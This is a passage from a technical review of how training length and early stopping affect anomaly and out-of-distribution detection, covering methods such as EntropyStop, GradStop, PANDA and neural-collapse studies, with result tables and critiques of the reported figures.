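Huang and colleagues proposed monitoring how evenly the total loss is spread over the examples. Their rule, EntropyStop, draws a fixed random sample of the training data and computes each example's share of the sample's loss, $u_i$. It then takes the entropy of those shares:

$$u_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}, \qquad H_L = -\sum_i u_i \log u_i$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the loss on example $i$, which is also its outlier score. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and falls when a few examples account for most of the loss.

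Suppose nine inliers and one outlier all start with a loss of 1. The entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. If the inliers' losses fall to 0.1 and the outlier's loss falls only to 0.9, the outlier accounts for half of the total loss and the entropy drops to 1.79. If the outlier's loss then falls to 0.1 as well, the entropy returns to 2.30. The best time to stop training is when the entropy is lowest.

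Real entropy curves are jagged, so the rule accepts a new minimum only if the curve has fallen fairly steadily since the last one. If the last accepted minimum was $e_i$ at step $i$, a lower value $e_q$ at step $q$ counts when

$$\frac{e_i - e_q}{\sum_{j=i+1}^{q} |e_j - e_{j-1}|} > R_{\text{down}}$$

The denominator is the total distance the curve has moved, up and down, so the ratio is 1 for a curve that only falls. In the main experiments, the threshold $R_{\text{down}}$ was 0.1. Training stopped after 100 steps without a new minimum, and the detector used the parameters saved at the last minimum.

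The supporting theorem shows only that entropy is more likely than not to fall when AUROC rises. It assumes inlier priority and several simplifications, such as independence between the current loss gap and its next change. In tests of the autoencoder and DeepSVDD on 47 datasets, the entropy and AUROC curves had a strong negative correlation on more than half of the datasets and a weak or positive one on the others.

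In an earlier version of the work, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of training time with that of other settings. They trained autoencoders on the vowels dataset with 64 combinations of learning rate, depth, dropout and similar settings. The final models averaged an AUROC of 0.824, with a standard deviation of 0.101 between configurations. Stopping training by entropy raised the average to 0.902 and cut the deviation to 0.033. Much of the apparent sensitivity to other settings therefore came from training for too long or too short a time.

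This also makes the rising curve that Zhang and colleagues found for an autoencoder on vowels harder to interpret. Their standard runs lasted 100 passes with one update per pass, so a curve that was still rising at the end might have started falling with more training.

### GradStop

GradStop uses gradients in place of losses. Zhang and colleagues took a fixed sample of 400 examples and, every ten epochs, selected the 20 with the largest gradients and the 20 with the smallest. Outliers usually have larger gradients, so the first group stands in for the outliers and the second for the inliers. For each group, the rule computes the cohesion, which measures how well the gradients agree in direction:

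$$C(G) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i g_i \right\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. With the idealised gradients in the earlier example, the inliers have a cohesion of 1. The outliers have a cohesion of about 0.10, because the lengths of their gradients total 960 but the sum of those gradients has a length of 98.

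Training continues while the small-gradient group is clearly more cohesive than the large-gradient group, or while its lead is growing. It also continues when the two are almost equally cohesive, because inlier priority sometimes takes a while to appear. Otherwise, after a waiting period, the rule stops training and returns to the last good checkpoint.

A second test measures the average angle between the two groups' summed gradients early in the run. If it exceeds 90 degrees, GradStop discards the training and uses the network with its random initial parameters.

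The angle test is in tension with the theorem. A larger angle lowers the theorem's threshold, which makes it easier for the loss gap to widen, but GradStop treats a large angle as a sign that training is useless. Zhang and colleagues justify the test by experiment. The autoencoder's average AUROC was 0.758 after full training, 0.760 with GradStop but no angle test, and 0.775 with the angle test included. These results suggest that nearly all of the gain came from datasets on which the test rejected training entirely, and very little from stopping partway through.

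AUROC changed differently during training in three of their case studies. On a dataset of glass samples, it rose for about 60 epochs and then fluctuated as the difference in cohesion between the two groups shrank. On wine, the two groups had similar cohesion throughout and AUROC swung up and down, though it was already above 0.8 after the first epoch. On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, AUROC rose for five epochs and then fell steadily. The large-gradient group stayed cohesive while the other lost cohesion, so the outliers had become the easier group to fit. Outliers that resemble one another can therefore be learned early even though they are rare.

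### Results on 47 datasets

Both groups tested their rules on the same 47 real tabular datasets, from medicine, finance, image processing and other fields. The detectors scored the records they had trained on. The table gives average AUROC, with the oracle checkpoint in the last column. RDP is a network trained to reproduce distances under a random projection, and NeuTraL AD compares each record with several learned transformations of it.

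| Tested by | Detector | Full training | EntropyStop | GradStop | Oracle checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Autoencoder | 0.741 | 0.768 | – | – |
| | RDP | 0.735 | 0.754 | – | 0.798 |
| | NeuTraL AD | 0.693 | 0.701 | – | 0.758 |
| | DeepSVDD | 0.637 | 0.679 | – | 0.747 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.775 | – |
| | RDP | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.747 | – |
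| | VAE | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.747 | – |
| | DeepSVDD | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.648 | – |

For the autoencoder, the average gain over full training was 0.027 with EntropyStop in its own paper's tests and 0.017 with GradStop. EntropyStop used about 8% of the full training time on an average dataset, and on some large datasets it stopped before the end of the first epoch.

EntropyStop's effect varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. In Huang and colleagues' per-dataset results, it improved the autoencoder on 31 datasets, made no difference on one and made it worse on 15. Thirteen gains exceeded 0.05, including a rise from 0.935 to 0.987 on shuttle. Four losses also exceeded 0.05, and the largest was a fall from 0.754 to 0.667 on magic. Some of these figures are imprecise because the datasets are tiny. The largest gain, from 0.608 to 0.807, was on wine, which contains only ten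 outliers.

Longer training did not generally harm the autoencoder. In a separate set of 300-step runs, Huang and colleagues found that its AUROC averaged 0.742 over all iterations, almost the same as the 0.744 at the final iteration. Stopping at a random iteration would therefore have worked about as well, on average, as finishing the run.

The rules also achieve only part of the gain possible from always choosing the best checkpoint. EntropyStop gained 0.019 of a possible 0.063 for RDP and 0.042 of a possible 0.110 for DeepSVDD. The possible gains are somewhat overstated, as with any oracle checkpoint.

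DeepSVDD's improvement from 0.502 to 0.648 under GradStop mostly reflects a very weak starting point. The fully trained detector did no better than chance, while Huang and colleagues' fully trained DeepSVDD scored 0.637, nearly as high as the improved version. Zhang and colleagues' results for individual datasets are also puzzling. They list an AUROC of 0.977 on speech, a dataset on which they say the autoencoder stayed near 0.5. The dataset names in that table may be out of order, so the average is safer to rely on than any single row.

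GradStop's rule uses no labels, but it also depends on thresholds that someone applying it to new data without labels could not know how to set. Zhang and colleagues set different thresholds for different detectors. For the autoencoder, the default settings did better than every alternative they list. The other settings in the grid averaged between 0.756 and 0.765, hardly better than full training.

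Isolation Forest, a much simpler method that uses no neural network, flags records that a few random cuts separate from the others. It averaged 0.762 in the same comparison and had the best average rank of the ten methods, just ahead of the autoencoder with GradStop.

### Where stopping without labels fails

EntropyStop fails when the records with high loss are not the ones labelled as outliers. Huang and colleagues call records "pseudo inliers" if they are labelled normal but have a higher loss than the average outlier. On ALOI, a set of object images, there were always more than 13 pseudo inliers for each labelled outlier, and entropy rose and fell with AUROC instead of moving in the opposite direction. On pendigits, another set of handwritten digits, the number of pseudo inliers grew quickly during training. A label-free rule depends on which records the network treats as unusual, and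 these may not be the ones the user wants to find.

EntropyStop's benefit also depends on the type of outlier. Huang and colleagues' 2023 study added three types of artificial outliers to 19 datasets. Clustered outliers form their own group away from the normal data, global outliers are scattered widely, and local outliers lie close to normal records. EntropyStop significantly improved detection of clustered and global outliers. For local outliers, AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.901 when they made up 10% of the data, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and fell from 0.910 to 0.900 when they made up 40%. Local outliers have gradients similar to those of the inliers, so the network does not learn them later than the inliers. Unleashing Mask had a similar limit with classifiers. Undoing late learning helped detect far OOD images but often not near ones.

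On speech and two other datasets, the autoencoder's AUROC stayed around 0.5 throughout training, so no checkpoint was useful. GradStop's angle test can be wrong. On a network-intrusion dataset called backdoor, it discarded the training even though the cohesion measure correctly indicated that training was helping.

Huang and colleagues also advise against using EntropyStop on pretrained networks. Pretraining shapes the losses before the first update, so the entropy curve may no longer follow detection performance.

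### Clean data and collapsing features

Pretrained networks have a stopping problem of their own, even with no outliers in the training set. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, in *PANDA* (2021), studied image detectors trained on clean examples of a single class, such as cats, and tested on everything else. They began with a ResNet trained on ImageNet and adapted its features $\psi$ to the normal class with the same kind of objective as DeepSVDD:

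$$L = \sum_{x} \lVert \psi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the average feature vector of the training images before adaptation. The aim is to pack the normal images tightly together so that anomalies stand out. But the loss reaches zero if the network maps every possible image to $c$, and a network that does so cannot detect anything. This differs from neural collapse in classifiers, where each class shrinks towards a point of its own.

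Useful features start to deteriorate well before complete collapse. On one CIFAR-100 class, all test images moved towards the centre during training, but the anomalies' distance from the centre relative to the training images' average distance first rose and then fell, as did AUROC. In this case, the objective itself causes the late decline, without contamination or atypical training examples.

The simplest remedy Reiss and colleagues tried was to stop training after a fixed number of batches, about 2,300 (15 epochs on CIFAR-10). This needs no anomalies for validation, but the right number may vary between datasets.

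Their second remedy chooses a checkpoint separately for each input. It saves the network every five epochs and records $s_t$, the average squared distance from the centre among the training images at checkpoint $t$. A new image's score is its largest relative distance at any checkpoint:

$$S(x) = \max_t \frac{\lVert \psi_t(x) - c \rVert^2}{s_t}$$

Suppose the average squared distances for the training images at three checkpoints are 4, 1 and 0.1. An anomaly with squared distances of 8, 5 and 0.1 has ratios of 2, 5 and 1, so its score is the largest of these, 5. With the final model alone, its score would be 1, which is average for the training images. A normal image with squared distances of 4, 1.1 and 0.1 scores only 1.1.

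A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, lets training run longer by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most in pretraining. The table compares the three remedies with the unadapted features.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Fixed stop | Checkpoint per input | Elastic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
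| FashionMNIST | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| DIOR (aerial images) | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Brief adaptation helped on four of the five datasets. On cats and dogs, the fixed stopping point came too late for some classes, and the detector did worse than the unadapted features. Using several checkpoints recovered almost all of that loss but did not improve on the original features. The paper gives no results for networks trained to full collapse, so it does not show how much better early stopping is than training to the end.

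Scoring each input at several checkpoints avoids a problem with Montazeran and Köthe's image models, whose best epoch depended on which anomalies the detector would be given. However, each image must pass through every saved network, and taking the maximum score makes normal images more likely to look unusual.

### Theory and data cleaning in 2026

Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, proved that a simple autoencoder has a period of training in which inlier priority holds. Their network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the encoder, the half that compresses the input. The inliers form clusters whose closest centres are a distance $\delta$ apart, and no inlier lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its own centre. An outlier counts as well separated if it is displaced by more than $\delta + 2\varepsilon$. With a suitable learning rate and under some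 regularity conditions, every inlier has a lower reconstruction error than every well-separated outlier between some training steps $T_1$ and $T_2$.

The guarantee ends at $T_2$, but the theorem does not prove that detection gets worse afterwards. To see what happens in practice, Kim and Kim trained small autoencoders for 1,000 epochs on 2,000 artificial points in three clusters and measured how long AUROC stayed at or above 0.9.

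| Factor | Favourable setting | Epochs at 0.9 or above | Unfavourable setting | Epochs at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 | 372 | 4.0 | 193 |
| Share of outliers | 3% | 391 | 25% | 94 |
| Largest to smallest cluster | 1:1 | 596 | 27:1 | 462 |
| Error on cluster centres at the start | 0.40 | 472 | 0.60 | 362 |

Contamination had the greatest effect, which fits the calculation with summed gradients. Unequal clusters shorten the period because the network may treat a small group of normal records as outliers. The detector could flag a rare but legitimate type of customer early in training for the same reason it flags fraud.

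None of these quantities is known in advance without labels, so the theorem cannot be used to decide when to stop training. It does suggest ways to lengthen the useful period. Kim and Kim used pretrained networks to convert some datasets to more compact representations, and started training from a running average of early parameters. These changes raised the average AUROC of ALTBI, a 2025 detector built on inlier priority, from 0.757 to 0.766 over 57 datasets. They did not help on SVHN, where the pretrained features did not form compact clusters.

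In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) use early training to clean the data and then train a separate detector on what remains. Their method, Bopeto, runs an autoencoder for only ten iterations and measures the cosine similarity between every record and its reconstruction after each one. It then calculates the standard deviation of the ten changes in similarity for each record. Isolation Forest identifies records with unusual standard deviations, and Bopeto deletes them.

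Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 11.2% on average. It kept at least 90% of the inliers, and in the best cases it removed all the contamination. Because the second detector trains on cleaner data, it should have fewer outliers to memorise, which should make early stopping less necessary.

The method still depends on anomalies being rare and behaving differently in the first few iterations. It worked poorly on heavily contaminated data, and it deleted normal records from clean data because it always flags something as unusual. Masakuna and colleagues also present it as protection against deliberate poisoning, but an attacker's examples need not behave like natural outliers, and networks learn some poisoned examples early.

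## Studies in which further training helps, and comparisons of finished models

Longer training should improve OOD detection in a classifier trained on clean data, according to a geometric argument based on neural collapse, a pattern that appears in the classifier's features late in training.

### Tight clusters and empty space

Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It occurs when training continues to lower the loss after a classifier already labels every training example correctly. The features of each class move towards their class mean, and the means spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from their common centre, is $-1/(C-1)$. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine is about −0.11,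 which is an angle of about 96 degrees.

The usual measure of the shrinking is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the means themselves, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. If every feature moved halfway towards its class mean and the means stayed put, NC1 would fall to a quarter of its value.

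Collapse could help detection because it leaves much of the feature space empty. Ten class means span only nine of the 512 dimensions in a ResNet-18's feature space, so an OOD input that lands between the clusters or in an unused direction should stand out. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured the cosine between each image's features and the nearest class mean in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average was 0.96 for training images, 0.72 for near OOD images and 0.70 for far ones. OOD feature vectors were also shorter.

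But ordinary training doesn't force OOD inputs into that empty space. Abrahao also states that, in theory, even under exact collapse, a score that uses only the direction of the logits can perform close to chance on near OOD inputs that point the same way as a known class, and one that uses only the length of the feature vector can do so on far OOD inputs. Detection would therefore still depend on the choice of score in a perfectly collapsed network.

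### Collapse in different layers of one network

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built networks with a weakly collapsed encoder and a strongly collapsed projector. The encoder has an extra loss term that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. The projector consists of two layers with weights fixed in the evenly spread arrangement that collapse produces.

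They trained three architectures for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested detection with the energy score on eight OOD datasets. They also measured transfer by training a new classifier on the frozen features to recognise the classes in each OOD dataset. The table compares the two parts with a standard network of the same architecture.

| Architecture | Features from | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
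|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Standard network | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard network | 1.11 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Standard network | 2.47 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

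Within each modified network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, and it detects better but transfers worse. Features that have shrunk to one point per class have lost the detail that a new task would need. The trade-off between detection and transfer also appeared across the layers of VGG17, where NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with FPR95 and −0.60 with transfer error.

The relation does not hold between networks. The standard VGG17 and ResNet-18 are more collapsed than the modified encoders but detect worse, while the ViT-Tiny projector is slightly less collapsed than the standard network and detects better. The clearest exception is in the tests of projector design, where two projectors with almost the same degree of collapse differed by 22 points in FPR95. The one-layer projector had an NC1 of 0.375 and an FPR95 of 87.4%, and the two-layer version had an NC1 of 0.393 and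 an FPR95 of 65.1%.

Harun and colleagues also changed single components. In an otherwise identical VGG17, fixing the projector's weights instead of learning them lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%. Classification error also fell, from 15.1% to 12.6%, so better classification may account for some of the gain. Normalising the projector's output to unit length lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%. This comparison is cleaner because classification error hardly changed.

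Haas, Yolland and Rabus proposed normalising features, and reported in 2023 that this makes a network collapse earlier and that collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better. If so, feature normalisation could provide the benefit of collapse without a very long training run. It differs from the logit normalisation of Wei and colleagues, which acts on the network's outputs.

The results of Harun and colleagues support the claim that collapse can help detection. But they trained all their networks for the same number of epochs, so the results don't support the claim that a later checkpoint of an ordinary run detects better than an earlier one.

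### OOD features at successive checkpoints

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 updates, about 15 epochs at their batch size. At regular intervals they saved the network and averaged the features of all images in an OOD dataset, either SVHN or CIFAR-100. They took the absolute cosine between this OOD mean and each class mean. The average of these cosines over classes moved towards zero as training went on, so the OOD mean became nearly perpendicular to the class means.

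Their score, also called NECO, builds on this. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, projects a new feature vector $z$ onto them with a matrix $P$, and compares lengths. With the sign that makes higher values more OOD, it is

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert P z(x) \rVert}{\lVert z(x) \rVert}$$

A feature vector with a component of length 4 inside the main directions and 3 outside them has a total length of 5 and scores 0.2. With the two components swapped, it scores 0.4.

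The mean of the OOD features can be perpendicular to the training data even when individual OOD images are not. If one OOD image leans towards the class "cat" and another towards "truck", their average may lean towards neither. Abrahao's measurements suggest that something like this happens. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, 65% of the squared length of OOD features lay in the few directions that the classifier uses, not far below the 72% for CIFAR-10 images. Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked the angle, not AUROC, so their curves show a favourable change in geometry but not how much it improved detection.

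Forcing OOD features to be perpendicular to the directions that the classifier uses can even harm detection. Abrahao tested PFS, a method that does this by training with extra outlier images. On near OOD images for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.938 with maximum softmax probability and 0.144 with distance to the nearest training features. Abrahao points out that a perpendicular vector is about equally far from every class, which removes information that distances normally carry. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an AUROC of 0.144 means that OOD images were usually closer to the training data than familiar images were.

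### Longer runs on CIFAR-100

The most direct evidence that longer training helps a classifier comes from a side experiment in *GEODE*, a paper mainly about a training method that shrinks the features of artificial outliers. For comparison, Abrahao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy for 100, 200, 300 and 400 epochs, with three seeds for each length. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

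| Length of run | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 0.8025 | 0.8081 | 0.8030 |
| 200 epochs | 0.8115 | 0.8166 | 0.8088 |
| 300 epochs | 0.8141 | 0.8192 | 0.8100 |
| 400 epochs | 0.8169 | 0.8203 | 0.8131 |

All three scores improve at every step. The total gains of 0.010 to 0.014 are several times the spread between seeds, but the gain at each step after epoch 200 is about as large as that spread.

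Other numbers in the paper make the size of the gain less certain. A second table gives a 100-epoch network an AUROC of 0.794 with energy and 0.778 with nearest neighbours, but a third table lists the same figures under 200 epochs. The first two tables differ at 100 epochs by more than the whole gain from training four times as long. The trend is more reliable than the size of the gain because it comes from a single set of runs.

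Abrahao attributes the improvement to neural collapse but does not report NC1 for each training length. Longer training may also have made the classifier more accurate, which could improve detection by itself.

Abrahao also reports results for a network trained with logit normalisation, which did worse than ordinary training at both 100 and 400 epochs but did not decline between them. AUROC stayed at 0.786 with softmax, and rose from 0.740 to 0.745 with energy and from 0.768 to 0.778 with nearest neighbours. These figures do not support Abrahao's statement that such a network gets worse with longer training because logit normalisation interferes with collapse.

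These appear to be separate runs, each with a learning rate that falls to almost zero by its last epoch. The 100-epoch network is therefore a finished model, not a checkpoint from the 400-epoch run, whose learning rate would still have been high at epoch 100. The table cannot show whether detection peaked partway through any of these runs.

### A diffusion model that became more informative

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* compares checkpoints from one training run of a diffusion model, and the last checkpoint, at epoch 500, was the most informative. A separate network predicts how a wave spreads from its starting shape, and the diffusion model estimates how likely the input and the prediction are together. The researchers used the same prediction network throughout.

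The joint likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x, \hat{y}) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The first is low when the starting shape $x$ is unusual, and the second is low when the prediction $\hat{y}$ is implausible for that shape. A rough derivation in the paper gives an upper limit on the prediction error that rises as the joint likelihood falls, so large errors should occur only where the likelihood is low. The researchers flagged inputs whose likelihood was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for 32 training examples.

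As the diffusion model trained, its average likelihood rose for both the training and test distributions, with one rapid jump. The same happened in Cook and colleagues' feature flow as its detection declined, but in the diffusion model likelihood became more closely aligned with prediction error. The diffusion model's output then stayed stable over the last 100 epochs, so epoch 500 was probably no better than epoch 400.

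This test compares likelihood with prediction error instead of measuring AUROC, so an unfamiliar wave that the network predicts well should get a high likelihood. An ordinary OOD test would count that as a miss. The unfamiliar waves also differed from the training waves by degrees, in how much fine detail their starting shapes contained, and some test waves were similar to the training waves. A model that is learning fine detail may keep improving at this task even if it would not improve at separating photographs from house numbers.

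The run also had only about 4% as many updates as the CIFAR-10 run in the Glow study, so a decline that starts later would not have appeared.

### Accuracy and detection across 56 training recipes

Longer training usually makes a classifier more accurate, so the final model would tend to be the better detector if detection reliably improved with accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues tested for that link in 56 fully trained ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in their training recipe. The recipes included adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), training with various image distortions, self-supervised pre-training and modern methods tuned for accuracy. The team tested 21 detectors on each network using eight OOD datasets, which ranged from images close to ImageNet, such as NINCO, to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

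Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, average AUROC declined slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.082). Over all the networks, the correlation was 0.04.

The rise comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, which trade accuracy for robustness, so it may reflect something particular to adversarial training. The fall is very weak, with a rank correlation of −0.082 that accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, but a correlation this small would not be significant with only 56 networks, so they must have counted each combination of network, detector and dataset separately. Those combinations are not independent, because hundreds of them share the same few networks. The result is good evidence against a strong positive link above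 the baseline, but only weak evidence of a real decline.

The size of the fall also varied widely between detectors. It was pronounced for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, and for SCALE, which rescales them. It was negligible for GEN, which uses the class probabilities, and for GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers. The performance of KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class, did not fall, though it was among the weaker detectors overall. Krumpl and colleagues think that ReAct and SCALE depend on activation patterns specific to the original recipe, which their designers probably used when developing them. Recipes with strong regularisation, such as those that train on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD images overlap more.

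Their results also suggest why accuracy should help the softmax score. Its AUROC for separating ID from OOD images averaged 0.907 for ID images the network classified correctly and 0.677 for those it misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If both values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would lift AUROC from 0.815 to 0.852 because fewer ID images would look anomalous. Going from 76% to 80% would add only 0.009, which a small change in the features could cancel. For GRAM the two values were almost identical (0.897 in both cases), so higher accuracy would not raise its AUROC in this way.

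None of these networks is an earlier checkpoint of another. A network that reaches 65% accuracy after full adversarial training has learned different features from an ordinary network that passes 65% during training and finishes at 76%. Training recipes also differ in several ways at once, including the loss, the images and the length of training. The curve over recipes therefore cannot be used to infer the curve over epochs, even though both can rise and then fall.

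### Double descent

Finished models can also be compared across network sizes. As networks get wider, test error often falls, rises near the width at which the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in detection.

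Their theoretical result concerns a linear classifier with two classes, trained on $n$ random examples using $p$ features. They define an OOD risk, which is the squared difference between the classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier that is confident on ID inputs and gives 0.5 on OOD inputs. Random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large tables of random numbers, gives bounds on this risk. The part that changes most is the factor

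$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p \le n-2, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p \ge n+2$$

which multiplies the noise in the data. With 100 examples, the factor is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90 and 98 for 98. It then falls to 11 for 110 features and about 1 for 200.

A classifier with as many features as examples has exactly one way to fit every noisy label, and that usually requires very large weights. These weights produce confident outputs for any input, familiar or not. With many more features, there are many ways to fit the data, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. The theorem gives an infinite risk at the peak, which cannot be true of the final outputs because they lie between 0 and 1, so the risk can never exceed 2. The infinite risk applies to the classifier's raw outputs before they are mapped into that range.

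The team trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at many widths, with five seeds each. The convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs. In the main tests, they gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, which makes double descent easier to see. Detection got worse near the width at which the networks were barely able to fit the training data, then recovered as width increased further. Scores that use the logits showed this most clearly, while some scores based only on features did not show it.

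The widest networks ended up better than narrow ones for some architectures but not others. The table compares a narrow network from before the dip with the widest one, both trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. An NC1 ratio above 1 means the widest network was more collapsed.

| Architecture | NC1, narrow ÷ wide | Accuracy, wide ÷ narrow | AUROC with softmax | AUROC with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
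| Four-block CNN | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.743 → 0.727 | 0.708 → 0.702 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.712 → 0.754 | 0.676 → 0.736 |
| Swin transformer | 1.70 | 1.07 | 0.619 → 0.654 | 0.555 → 0.669 |
| Vision transformer | 2.32 | 0.89 | 0.652 → 0.630 | 0.631 → 0.668 |

The vision transformer is informative because its wide version was less accurate but more collapsed. This version detected anomalies better with the energy score and worse with the softmax score. Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that collapse predicts the benefit of width better than accuracy does. The energy results are consistent with this conclusion, but the comparison covers only four architectures, and the vision transformer's softmax result is evidence against it.

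Every convolutional network in the study trained for the same 4,000 epochs, so the dip appears across networks of different widths, not over the course of training. Earlier researchers found that test error can also go through a double descent over epochs, as a single network passes the point of fitting its data. The width experiments do not test whether detection does the same. If it did, a run that ended during the dip would make an early checkpoint look better than the final model, and more training would reverse the result.

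### Reconciling these results with the earlier peaks

The comparisons differ in what changed and in what the researchers measured.

| Study | What varied | Score | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harun and colleagues | Layer and network design | Energy | Stronger collapse goes with better detection within a network, less reliably between networks |
| Ben Ammar and colleagues, *NECO* | Checkpoint | None (angle between feature means) | OOD mean becomes more perpendicular to the class means |
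| Abrahao | Length of the whole run | Softmax, energy, nearest neighbour | Near OOD detection improves slightly |
| *Towards a Certificate of Trust* | Checkpoint | Joint likelihood | Tracks prediction error better, then levels off |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Training recipe | 21 detectors | Rises with accuracy up to the baseline, then falls very slightly |
| Ben Ammar and colleagues, double descent | Network width | Scores from logits, features or both | Gets worse near the fitting threshold, then usually recovers |

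Only two of the six studies varied the checkpoint, and neither of those comparisons used AUROC. The six studies therefore don't contradict the finding that Zhu and colleagues' classifier detected anomalies best around epoch 60 of 100, or that the Glow model got worse on SVHN. The results closest to conflicting are those of Zhu and colleagues, who found a late decline, and Abrahao, who found a gain from longer training. Both trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and used the energy score, so the choice of loss or score cannot explain the difference.

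The type of OOD input might explain why the results differ. Zhu and colleagues found their mid-training peak on CIFAR-100 with iNaturalist photographs, which are far OOD, while Abrahao used near OOD images. Unleashing Mask, which undoes late learning, also made CIFAR-100 networks worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which make up half of Abrahao's near OOD test. RoBERTa showed a similar split between new topics and new domains. Late training may teach a classifier the fine distinctions that near OOD detection needs while making it overconfident on inputs that are plainly different. Abrahao gives no comparable series for far OOD images, so nobody has yet shown both trends in the same runs.

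Training length is a second possible explanation, and both explanations could be true. A 400-epoch run might peak at epoch 240, decline, and still end with a better model than a 100-epoch run. In that case, both using a longer schedule and stopping early within it would help.

The type of score matters more in other cases. On new domains, fine-tuning had opposite effects on RoBERTa's distance and softmax scores, and extra width had opposite effects on the vision transformer's energy and softmax scores. A claim that training helps or harms detection is therefore incomplete without the type of score used.

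Losses that change the features or logits also affect OOD detection. Wei and colleagues found that logit normalisation helped in tests without near OOD images, but it did worse than plain cross-entropy on Abrahao's near OOD images. Harun and colleagues found that FPR95 was 6.7 points lower with cross-entropy than with squared error, although both losses lead to neural collapse.

Feature compression has no consistent effect either. Harun and colleagues link tighter features to better detection, whereas Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline in detection under modern training recipes to compressed features. RoBERTa's classes also tightened as its distance-based detection declined. Tight clusters help only if OOD inputs stay outside them, and NC1 doesn't measure this because it is computed only from ID features.

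Runs like Abrahao's could settle much of this disagreement. Saving checkpoints throughout the 100-epoch and 400-epoch runs, and scoring each one on both near and far OOD images, would separate the effect of a longer schedule from that of stopping early. Recording NC1 and the OOD features' distance from the class means at the same checkpoints would show whether detection declines when OOD inputs move into the clusters.

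## What the proposed explanations prove

Two explanations for the success of early checkpoints include mathematics. Montazeran and Köthe apply an argument about overlapping distributions to their generative models, and Zhu and colleagues give a theorem about Gaussian mixtures for classifiers. Neither contains a variable for training time. A third explanation, based on the order in which networks learn features, has no theorem about detection, but it makes a prediction that can be checked against existing results.

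### When the true density is not the best detector

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, show that a perfect model of the training data is not always the best possible detector if ID and OOD inputs can coincide. Let $P(x)$ be the true probability of an input under the ID source and $Q(x)$ its probability under the OOD source. An input can have a high $P(x)$ and an even higher $Q(x)$, and $P$ alone cannot reveal this.

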